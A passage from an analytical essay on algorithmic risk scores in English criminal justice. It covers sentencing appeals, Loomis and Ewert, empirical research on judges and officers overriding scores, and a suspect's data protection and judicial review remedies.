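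Judges can make the finding with little or no help from a score. In *R v Carl MacDowall*, the judge refused a request for a pre-sentence report and imposed an extended sentence with 17 years in custody, because he wanted the Parole Board to be involved in the man's release. In *R v Adam Daniel Froom* (2026), the sentencing judge's reasons, as quoted by the Court of Appeal, relied on Froom's "history of wilful offending" and his disregard for court orders. Froom had 28 convictions, including nine for offences against the person, and had assaulted two partners.

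Judges may consider adverse material that never led to a conviction, according to New Law Journal. Defendants sometimes object, as a man did in *Regina v X* (2025) after a pre-sentence report put several unproven allegations before the judge. HMPPS tells its officers to include such behaviour in their assessments and to check how reliable the information is. Because the scores count only convictions and other formal sanctions, this information gives an officer a legitimate reason to judge the risk to be higher than the score indicates. Including it can also allow untested allegations to influence the assessment.

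### Two low scores and two quashed findings

The Court of Appeal case *R v AGP* (2025) concerned a 55-year-old man with no previous convictions who had pleaded guilty to 14 counts of sexual activity with his partner's daughter. The probation officer wrote that the assessment tools had predicted a low likelihood of reoffending, sexual or otherwise, but in her professional opinion the likelihood was greater. She assessed him as posing a high risk of serious harm.

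The judge called this view "well-reasoned" and found the man dangerous. He also relied on the man's limited insight and his new relationship with a woman who had a daughter of a similar age. The sentence was seven and a half years in custody with an extended licence of four and a half years.

The Court of Appeal removed the extended licence and left the seven and a half years in place. It found that the officer had countered a low score with an "unreasoned conclusion". She relied only on the man's denial that he was attracted to children and his blaming of the victim, and the court did not consider this enough. There was one victim and no wider pattern of offending, and nothing suggested that he had behaved improperly towards the new partner's daughter. The judge had also come close to requiring the man to prove that he was safe, and had not considered whether a court order restricting his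 behaviour would deal with any risk.

The judge may also have confused two kinds of risk. He said that the report put the man at a high risk of reoffending. In the passages that the Court of Appeal quotes, the officer described a high risk of serious harm and reported that the tools rated reoffending as unlikely. Both can be true, because someone may be unlikely to offend again but likely to cause serious harm if he does.

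*R v Fowler*, decided four months earlier, was similar. According to Casemine's *Clarifying the Requirement for Dangerousness Findings under Section 280*, Raymond Fowler had been convicted of sexual offences against three children between 1990 and 2008. He scored as a low risk of reconviction on both OGRS and RSR, but the report also described a high risk of harm. The judge found him dangerous without reconciling the two. The Court of Appeal quashed that finding and instead imposed an ordinary eight-year sentence for the main offence.

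In both cases a person overrode the computer's score, and the Court of Appeal wanted to know why. This is reasonable and matches HMPPS's rule about explaining a departure from a score. But the court did not ask in either case for similar reasons from an officer who agrees with a score. If officers have to justify only their disagreements, they have an incentive to agree, much as Sergeant Clarke did.

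The court in *AGP* also did not discuss which tools had produced the low rating or how often they were wrong. That discussion might have helped the defence. Although the earlier tool for contact sexual offences underestimated reoffending, only 0.8% of the men it rated low had another proven contact offence within two years. The prosecution could have replied that many sexual offences never reach a court, and that a two-year forecast is a poor guide to the risk posed by a man who will first spend years in prison. The judge needed to consider both points, which the word "low" did not convey.

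### Judges who rejected or relied on the report

Some judges treat an offender as dangerous despite a pre-sentence report to the contrary. LCCSA's *R v (1) Shaun Michael Taylor (2) Jamie Winston Taylor* (2007), a note by a London association of criminal defence solicitors, describes a judge who gave an extended sentence to a man of previous good character, although according to the pre-sentence report he did not pose a significant risk to the public in general. The Court of Appeal held that the judge was wrong. A judge is therefore free to depart from a report, but that freedom is of limited use without supporting evidence.

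LCCSA's *R v Brian Boswell* (2007) records that the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of dangerousness and rejected as unfounded the criticism of the probation tools behind the report. The case is weak support for today's tools. It long predates the 2026 predictors, and the law then required judges to presume that some repeat offenders were dangerous, so the finding depended less on the report than it would now.

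The judgment in *AGP* does not mention section 49 of the Data Protection Act, although the section was in force at both the sentencing and the appeal hearing. Casemine's list of the authorities cited in *Fowler* does not include the Act either. This is unsurprising, because both men could win on ordinary sentencing law, and a claim that no human was meaningfully involved would have been hopeless when the judges had preferred a human's assessment to the tools' scores. A defendant whose judge adopted a high score would have more reason to raise section 50A.

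### The Parole Board

The Parole Board faces a similar question years later, when it decides whether a prisoner still needs to be confined to protect the public. Its panels also see OASys assessments, but they have a better chance to test them, because at an oral hearing the panel and the prisoner's lawyer can question the probation officer and any psychologist who has assessed the prisoner. The Board has updated its *Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024) for members to cover current tools, including those for terrorism.

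Courts treat reasons in parole decisions much as they do in sentencing. In *R (Wells) v Parole Board* (2019), the High Court held that a panel has a heightened duty to give reasons when it rejects expert evidence. In *R (Pearce) v Parole Board* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted that the Board could take unproven allegations into account. Although neither ruling depended on how a scoring tool works, it follows that a panel may assess risk as higher than a low score indicates because of something the score did not include, provided that it explains why.

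### Loomis and Ewert

Courts in the United States and Canada have dealt more directly with the tools. *State v Loomis* (2016) concerned Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the factors because it treated the weighting as a trade secret.

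Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because he could not test the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores. It also accepted that the judge would have passed the same sentence without them. But it ruled that a judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority defendants.

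The warnings are useful, but the main problem remains that a judge who learns a tool may be unfair to some groups still cannot tell whether it was unfair to the defendant, or how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice has published accuracy figures for its earlier tools. A warning that gave those figures, and the percentage each risk label represents, would help a judge more than the general cautions in *Loomis*.

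In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held the prison service responsible for checking the risk assessment tools it used. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the service had used to assess him, arguing that developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The majority did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected his constitutional claims. But Canadian prison law required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The majority held that the service had broken this duty because it had known about the concerns for years and had not done the research to resolve them.

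*Ewert* concerned prison decisions, not sentencing, but its reasoning suits tools whose results one authority passes to another. The Ministry of Justice can commission a study of whether the CSRP works for Black defendants, but a judge in a single case cannot. The nearest duty in Part 3 is section 38, which requires personal data to be accurate. However, the Act defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading about a matter of *fact*, and the Ministry could say that a forecast is not a fact. The equality duty in *Bridges* is therefore a stronger basis for the argument. The Ministry has already broken down its results by ethnicity for the earlier tools, which is much of what the Canadian court wanted, and it would need to do the same for the new ones.

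### New tools and guidance for judges

HMPPS's methods are still changing. Statewatch reported plans to replace OASys in 2026, though HMPPS's March guidance still required staff to use it. The UK government's study of serious violence, published in December 2025, compared 40-input models for men built on local police data alone, on local data combined with national police records, and on all the available data. Local records could make forecasts more accurate, but they may also include suspicions that never reached a court, which the current scores exclude.

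The Ministry's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) includes wider use of AI transcription in probation, and promises that AI will support human judgement and not replace it. Transcription can still affect risk scores, because an officer's interview notes help to determine the OASys answers. If software wrongly summarised what Lewis said about his drinking and the officer missed the mistake, it could change his score, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

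The judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, is mainly about generative tools such as chatbots. Judges remain personally responsible for anything they issue, and the guidance warns them about false citations, bias and confidential information. It is more useful to a judge summarising papers with a chatbot than to one who reads "CSRP: high" in a report and needs to know that the "high" band starts at 3%.

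### What the appeal system does not check

A sentencing judge meets several of the ICO's criteria more easily than a custody sergeant. The judge has full authority over the sentence, acts before it takes effect and normally has the facts of the offence as well as the report. The defence can point out what the score missed. The judge must also explain the sentence in open court, which leaves a better record than a tick in a custody log. *AGP* shows that the Court of Appeal will examine whether the evidence supports the judge's reasons.

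The ICO also expects a reviewer to understand a tool's logic and limitations, but neither section 308 nor *Lang* requires this of a judge. A judge can give careful reasons while misunderstanding a score, and an appeal will correct the mistake only if someone notices it. The defence will struggle to notice it without having seen the OASys answers. Appeals also concentrate on the most serious sentences. A defendant who gets a stricter community order because of a high score has less reason to appeal, and may not know that the score affected the sentence.

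The hardest case for section 50A would be one in which the probation officer and the judge both agree with a high score. *AGP* suggests that the officer would need to identify evidence for the conclusion, but the court did not have to decide whether the score could be that evidence. If it could, the officer might cite the score and the judge might cite the officer, so the sentencing decision would contain two sets of human reasons that both came from the same calculation.

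## Do people correct algorithmic scores in practice?

The test of meaningful human involvement protects people only if a reviewer can improve on a score, or at least notice when it is wrong. Most research on this concerns American judges, who often depart from risk scores but usually do not make their decisions more accurate by doing so. Officials in some other jobs nearly always agree with their tools' results, which may or may not mean that they have stopped exercising their own judgement.

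### Two randomised trials

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 bail decisions from the larger trial, which took place in four Utah counties. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation. For the rest, the judge decided without it. There was no hearing, so judges relied on the charges, a short statement from the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up.

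Judges who had not seen the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in about 58% of cases, and those who had seen it disagreed in about 52%. In most of these disagreements, the PSA recommended release without payment and the judge demanded cash bail. This happened in 46.1% of all cases in which the judge had seen the recommendation.

An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the same scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found disagreement in 30.1% of cases where judges did not see the PSA and 24.5% where they did. In both places, showing judges the score reduced disagreement by about six cases per hundred.

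The score slightly changed decisions in Dane County, but not outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which found new offending in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not measurably change either. The researchers' best guess was that the PSA had not sorted people well in that county and that bail rarely affected what people did. They estimated that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released without payment but behave if they had to pay.

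The trial also gives some support for keeping a human decision-maker. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, following the PSA automatically would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent offences than leaving the decision to the judge, including by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but the models available in 2024 were much weaker, so that result may not hold for today's models.

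Whether the PSA helped in Utah depends on how one weighs different mistakes. It made judges more lenient on average, which looks like an improvement to someone who thinks unnecessary bail does a lot of harm, but less so to someone who mainly fears new crimes. Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general for estimating what a person will do if nobody intervenes, rather than whether intervening would help. Lewis's 60% is limited in this way. A sergeant who considers whether the programme would make him less likely to burgle another house is adding something the score lacks, and that is arguably more useful to know.

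### When judges override a score

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override a score, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using cases from a large city on the east coast of the United States, where the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges released almost everyone. The paper uses those judges' cases to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

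They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked whether those 80 missed court or were arrested again less often than the 80 with the lowest scores would have been. This avoids penalising a judge for being lenient.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

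The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

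These figures may not carry over to England and Wales. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the prosecutor almost never attended. A magistrate who hears from both sides, or a sergeant who talks to Lewis, has more information to correct a score with, though it may also include more distractions. Bail judges in that city also had only one lawful aim, to prevent missed court dates and new offences, while a sentencing judge has several.

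*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines sentencing in Virginia, where courts across the state began receiving risk scores in 2002 for many people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The state recommended that the lowest-scoring quarter avoid jail or prison, or at least get a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

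The score influenced sentencing, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for a lighter sentence and seemed to use the score less over time. The researchers found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. Many of those departures from the score were probably poor forecasts, but they were defensible as sentencing decisions because courts have long treated youth as a reason to punish less severely, and courts in England and Wales do so too.

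In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, judges were more likely to use their discretion to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

| Study | Decisions | How often people departed from the tool | Effect |
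|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Bail, Utah | About 52% of cases with the score, 58% without | Better or worse depending on how one values mistakes |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail, Dane County | 24.5% with the score, 30.1% without | No gain in accuracy from showing the score, but judges beat the tool alone |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail, a large eastern city | 18% | Worse than the tool for about 90% of judges |
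| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing, Virginia | More than half of recommendations for a lighter sentence | No clear change in reoffending |

### Officials who rarely disagree

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges and found little sign of automation bias, the usual worry about human review. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. They concluded that scores had changed bail and sentencing decisions modestly at most, and that this should calm lawyers' fears. But they note that the good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States.

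Spanish officials seem to depart from their tools' ratings much less often. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners on 43 risk factors. It affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to Euronews (2024). Staff can disagree with its ratings, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessments appear to match them in the great majority of cases. Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the danger to victims of domestic abuse. Officials told *The New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept its rating about 95% of the time.

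The legal scholar Daniel Martínez Cristóbal argues that both tools have led professionals to disregard their own judgement. He may be right, but agreement between staff opinions and scores does not prove it alone. If the staff who assess a prisoner also supply the answers behind the score, their opinion and the score will tend to match because both come from the same interview.

A change to a tool used in American immigration detention gives clearer evidence of deference. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. The people in custody had not suddenly become more dangerous as a group, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone, which offset part of that increase. Sergeant Clarke, who needed an inspector's approval to depart from a score, faced a similar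 constraint.

People sometimes defer to an algorithm for reasons other than trust in it. Albright, an economist, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the predictions had not changed, so judges were responding to the recommendation itself. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation.

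Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. Custody sergeants do not stand for election, but they know that someone will ask why if they reject a "high risk" rating and Lewis then commits a serious offence. They are unlikely to be questioned if they accept the rating and he misses a place on the programme that he should have had.

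### Experiments on officials

Experiments can separate trust in a computer from trust in advice generally. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make hypothetical decisions with the help of a prediction. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants.

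The researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but not in the third, which tested civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities in that case had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

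These results offer a police force only limited reassurance. People who follow an algorithm no more than they follow an expert may still follow both too much. And an officer who accepts high scores for suspects from one ethnic group but questions them for others is certainly exercising discretion. If an audit counted overrides, that officer's overrides would count in the force's favour.

Scores can also help people make better forecasts. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The participants included members of the public, students and professionals who work with the tool. An earlier, 2022 version of the study reports that algorithmic support systematically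 made predictions more accurate. However, participants in an exercise like this don't have other prisoners waiting to be assessed and aren't blamed for mistakes.

### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

A low override rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove rubber-stamping, because officers may agree with a good tool. The rate also depends on the cut-off for each recommendation, so moving the cut-off would change the rate even if people's decisions stayed the same. The PSA is scored the same way everywhere, but each area decides what to recommend for each score. The recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Dane County and more lenient in Utah.

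A high override rate proves just as little, because the best and worst judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues overrode the algorithm about equally often.

It is more useful to look at which cases officers override. Suppose two police stations each handle 200 suspects rated high risk, and officers at each station override the score ten times. At each station, 20 of the 200 files contain strong evidence against the rating, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else.

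| | Departures in the 20 files with strong contrary evidence | Departures in the other 180 files | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| Station B | 1 | 9 | 5% |

Officers at Station A are probably reading the files, although they miss more than half of the problems. Officers at Station B override the score at the same rate, but for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. To make this comparison, the force would need someone who has not seen the officers' decisions to mark which files in a sample conflict with the score.

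A force can also plant errors in training files, such as a conviction that plainly belongs to someone else, and count how many officers notice. Airports test their security staff in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The force should do this only in exercises, because a planted error in a real case could deny someone a place on a programme.

In another exercise, half the officers could receive Lewis's file with a "high" rating and the other half the same file with a "moderate" rating. If 90% of the first group refuse him a place and only 30% of the second group do, the officers are deciding mainly by the label. Some difference is reasonable because a score is meant to provide information, but a gap that wide would be hard to explain if the officers had read the file carefully.

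A force could copy the American trials by withholding the score from officers in a random selection of real cases. This would show how much the score changes outcomes. A small force might need a year or more to collect enough cases.

The time an officer spends on a file is easy to measure but also easy to misread, because a sergeant who had a file open for 20 minutes may have been dealing with a fight in the cells instead of reading it. A better sign is whether officers spend longer on files that conflict with the score, since someone who looks only at the score has no reason to slow down.

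Few organisations seem to have evidence of this kind. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of its draft guidance, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations adopting AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% said they had no oversight. These figures are self-reported, as was Uber's claim that its staff checked.

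### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green reviewed the research available in 2022 and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that rules on human review require. He argues that such rules can do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will check its output, and when the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. In a custody suite that person is the sergeant, who did not choose the tool and may never have seen its error rates.

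Part 3 also gives a force an incentive to use a reviewer who looks convincing on paper, even if the reviewer never changes anything. If a weak review passes as meaningful, the force does not owe Lewis the safeguards in section 50C.

Field evidence that judges often disagree with scores is more encouraging than Green expected, but it answers only part of his argument. He was worried about whether people can correct a tool, and the judges in the bail study who overrode it mostly made things worse. So frequent disagreement doesn't show that human review is an effective safeguard.

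The Dane County results are a stronger reply, because the judge did better than the tool alone. When a tool is weak, a human who often disagrees with it may prevent a good deal of harm, and a force often cannot know in advance how weak its tool is. The skilled minority in the bail study also show that a person with relevant information can do better than even a fairly good algorithm.

People who decide without a score do not always think carefully either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three in four participants. A later study found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. A magistrate who relies on two facts does not obviously give a defendant more attention than one who relies on a score.

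Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants made the tool's forecasts less effective, but they were applying a principle that the tool's scores did not reflect. Green accepts that officials need discretion to respond to individual circumstances. He does not propose leaving decisions to computers or banning algorithms altogether.

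He proposes moving the scrutiny to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Parts of this already exist in the UK. After *Bridges*, a force must take reasonable steps to find out whether its software is biased, and West Yorkshire planned a trial of its domestic abuse tool with advice from the ICO. But sections 50A to 50D do not require a force to show, before using a tool on suspects, that its officers can catch the tool's mistakes.

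Green is persuasive about what should happen before a force adopts a tool, but people still need to review individual cases. Even if a test before adoption shows that a tool is wrong about four people in ten, somebody has to notice that the fourth conviction on Lewis's record is not his.

### What helps reviewers

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to decide before they see the computer's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, describes an experiment with 199 participants that tested this and other ways of making people stop and think. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants disliked the most effective designs most, so a force that introduced one should expect complaints. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, which is quite different from deciding whether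 to charge someone with burglary.

The ICO advised West Yorkshire Police to follow this sequence, which also leaves a record of what officers thought before they saw the score.

More information about the case can help too. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm's predictions led radiologists to more correct decisions on average only when they also received contextual information. A custody system that shows the score beside the interview notes and the victim's statement should therefore work better than one that shows only the score. Based on their survey, Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching people which facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test whether such training works.

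Feedback is harder to provide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without that feedback. A sergeant who predicts what Lewis will do over two years will probably never find out whether the prediction was right. A force could send officers a yearly summary of what happened to the people they had assessed.

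A police force would probably struggle to identify which officers are good at overriding scores so that it could leave the decisions to them. Angelova and colleagues had nearly 38,000 cases, but could estimate only what share of judges beat the algorithm. Their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably, and a single police force would have far fewer cases.

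## How can a person challenge a decision shaped by a score?

A person can use the safeguards in section 50C only if a decision was solely automated, and the authority that made it holds almost all the evidence of whether it was. Suppose Lewis's force tells him in a letter that he is "not suitable" for the programme and will face prosecution for burglary. If the force regards Sergeant Allen's ten-second signature as a human decision, it will not tell Lewis that the decision was solely automated. He would get the same letter if Sergeant Brown had read the whole file.

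Data protection law gives Lewis some access to the information the force holds about him. He can also ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Judicial review does not depend on section 50A, so it may help him even if Brown made the decision.

### Finding out about the score

Under section 45 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, Lewis can ask the force for a copy of his personal data and any available information about where the data came from. This data includes his score and the age and convictions used to calculate it, so the reply could reveal that the model counted another man's conviction. The reply would probably leave out the 50% threshold and the weight of each predictor, because these are not data about Lewis and section 45 gives no right to an explanation of a score.

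Section 44 may help Lewis more. In specific cases, it requires a controller to give people any further information they need to exercise their rights under Part 3, and Lewis can hardly contest an automated refusal without knowing that a computer scored him. The force would reply that he has no right to contest it, because a sergeant made the decision. A court would then have to examine what the sergeant did before ruling on what Lewis was entitled to know.

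The force can withhold data where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must normally tell Lewis in writing that it has withheld data and why, and he can ask the ICO to check that the restriction was lawful. The force can leave out the explanation if it would defeat the purpose of the restriction, but it must still tell him of his right to go to the ICO or a court.

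The force has a month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex or Lewis has made several. It only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Some replies take much longer. ITPro's *Met police hit with enforcement notice over data request backlog* reports that the Metropolitan Police had more than 1,700 unanswered requests, hundreds of them over three months old.

Once Lewis faces trial, the prosecution must also disclose unused material that might reasonably undermine its case or assist his. A reoffending score will rarely qualify, because it has no bearing on whether he committed this burglary. It could become relevant if his lawyers argued that the prosecution should never have started.

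If Lewis does not know whether his force uses scores, he might find out from a public register. Government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, notes that the standard is based on guidance rather than statute and did not extend to the wider public sector. Some forces publish records anyway, as Hampshire and Thames Valley did for their domestic abuse models. Public Law Project, a charity, compiled its own register, which covered 55 public-sector tools in 2023. An entry shows that a tool exists, but Lewis would still have to find out whether an officer used it on him.

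Freedom of information requests can produce policies, test results and totals, and Fair Trials used them to obtain its figures on HART. Responses are not always quick. In March 2026 the ICO served an enforcement notice on the Metropolitan Police over its handling of such requests, according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026). The force had complied with an earlier notice from 2024, but its response rate was still not acceptable.

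### What the force's records can prove

Section 62 of *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* requires logs of collecting, consulting, altering, disclosing, combining and erasing personal data. Until August 2025, the logs also had to show the justification for consulting or disclosing the data. Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, removed that requirement. The government thought that officers who looked at records improperly were unlikely to log an honest reason, and that reasons would be difficult for police systems to record.

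Lewis loses less from this than he might expect, because the justification would have explained why Allen opened the record, not the reason for the decision. An entry such as "custody assessment" would not have told him whether Allen read the file. The log still covers what the ICO's *What is logging?* calls the "who, what and when". The times may be his best evidence, because they could show that Allen signed the refusal within a minute of opening the score. Section 62 does not require the log to show which version of a model produced a score, where the cut-off was or what the officer concluded.

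Lewis has no express right to see the logs, though the ICO can demand them. The force may use them only for certain purposes, which include verifying that its processing was lawful, self-monitoring, and criminal proceedings. A claim that the force broke Part 3 falls under the first purpose, but a claim that the refusal was irrational is harder to bring under it. The force could still give the court the same facts in a witness statement.

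### Complaints and the Gangs Matrix

Lewis can complain to the force first. The 2025 Act requires the force to help him complain, for instance with an online form, to acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and to respond without undue delay. He can then go to the ICO, which gained the power to compel witnesses to attend interviews and could in principle ask Sergeant Allen what he read before he signed. But the ICO says it will use its new powers where necessary for the most serious cases, and a case about one man's place on a programme may not qualify. The Court of Appeal has also held, in *R (Delo) v Information Commissioner* (2023), that the ICO need not reach a final view on the merits of every complaint.

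The ICO's best-known action against a police scoring tool concerned the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix. The force created the matrix after the 2011 riots and gave each person on it a harm score and a red, amber or green label. Yeung and Harkens describe how being listed could lead to closer surveillance, stop and search, or arrest for minor offences. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Polices Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports Amnesty International's finding that 40% of those listed had a harm score of zero, meaning the police had no record of them being involved in a violent offence. Fewer than 5% had a red label.

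In November 2018 the ICO served an enforcement notice on the force. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the database had a valid purpose, but the force used it unlawfully by failing to distinguish properly between victims and offenders and by sharing the data too widely. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* lists other failings. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed, so officers kept monitoring them. The force also had no equality impact assessment, and for several years nobody had effectively overseen the data centrally.

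In response to the notice, the force removed 374 people from the database, and the ICO accepted that it had complied. The force later abandoned the database. The published findings cover records, sharing and oversight, but not whether an officer who saw a red label thought about the person it described. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO dealt with the case under the Data Protection Act 1998, so it is not a precedent for Part 3. A person like Lewis could draw on the case if his force kept bad records or failed to supervise its scoring tool, but it would help him much less if his complaint was that a sergeant had not read his file.

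He may also struggle to get the ICO's attention. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported a threat of legal action over thousands of complaints that the ICO had allegedly ignored. Critics called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin". Open Rights Group's campaign page *Reset the ICO* reports that one of 25,582 complaints in 2024 led to "regulatory action". This probably understates the ICO's success, since a complaint can prompt an organisation to correct a mistake without formal action. The ICO has said it lacks the resources to deal with "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026).

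### Going to court under the Act

Lewis can ask a court for a compliance order under section 167 and compensation under section 169 without waiting for the ICO. He generally has six years to bring the claim.

His strongest data protection claim may concern the accuracy of the data rather than human involvement. If the model counted someone else's conviction, section 46 requires the force to correct the record without undue delay. If nobody can establish whose conviction it is, the force must restrict its use of the data. The force must also tell any organisation it gave the wrong data to, and that organisation must correct its own copy. The Act does not expressly require the force to recalculate the score or reopen the refusal, but the force would find it very hard to defend upholding a refusal it knew was based on false data.

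A claim based on section 50C is harder, because the only breach would be the missing safeguards. A court could order the force to hear his representations and have a person reconsider his case, but it could not give him the place. Compensation would depend on what he lost, and the force would argue that a careful sergeant would have refused him too. He could still claim for distress, but perhaps not for the consequences of the prosecution.

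Lewis would also have to prove that Allen's involvement was not meaningful. A claimant normally has to prove a breach, and sections 50A to 50D do not change that. Section 53, in the same chapter, does reverse the burden by requiring a controller that rejects a request as excessive to show that it was. The force could argue that Parliament would have done the same for human involvement if it had wanted the controller to bear the burden. Lewis could reply that section 56 requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with Part 3. A sensible compromise would be for Lewis to produce some sign that Allen's review was a rubber stamp, such as the times in the log, and for the force then to explain what Allen did.

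No reported UK judgment appears to have decided whether human involvement was meaningful under Part 3. Lewis's lawyers would have to build their case from the ICO's guidance, the minister's statements to Parliament and rulings on other laws.

### The duty to inquire

In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales lists the questions a judge usually asks in a judicial review. They include whether the authority followed a fair procedure, stayed within its powers and reached a decision that was reasonably open to it. An authority must also inform itself properly before it decides. The judge does not ask whether the refusal was the best decision.

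That last duty comes from a 1976 dispute about schools. After an election, the new council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, and the Education Secretary directed it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the Education Secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Education Secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

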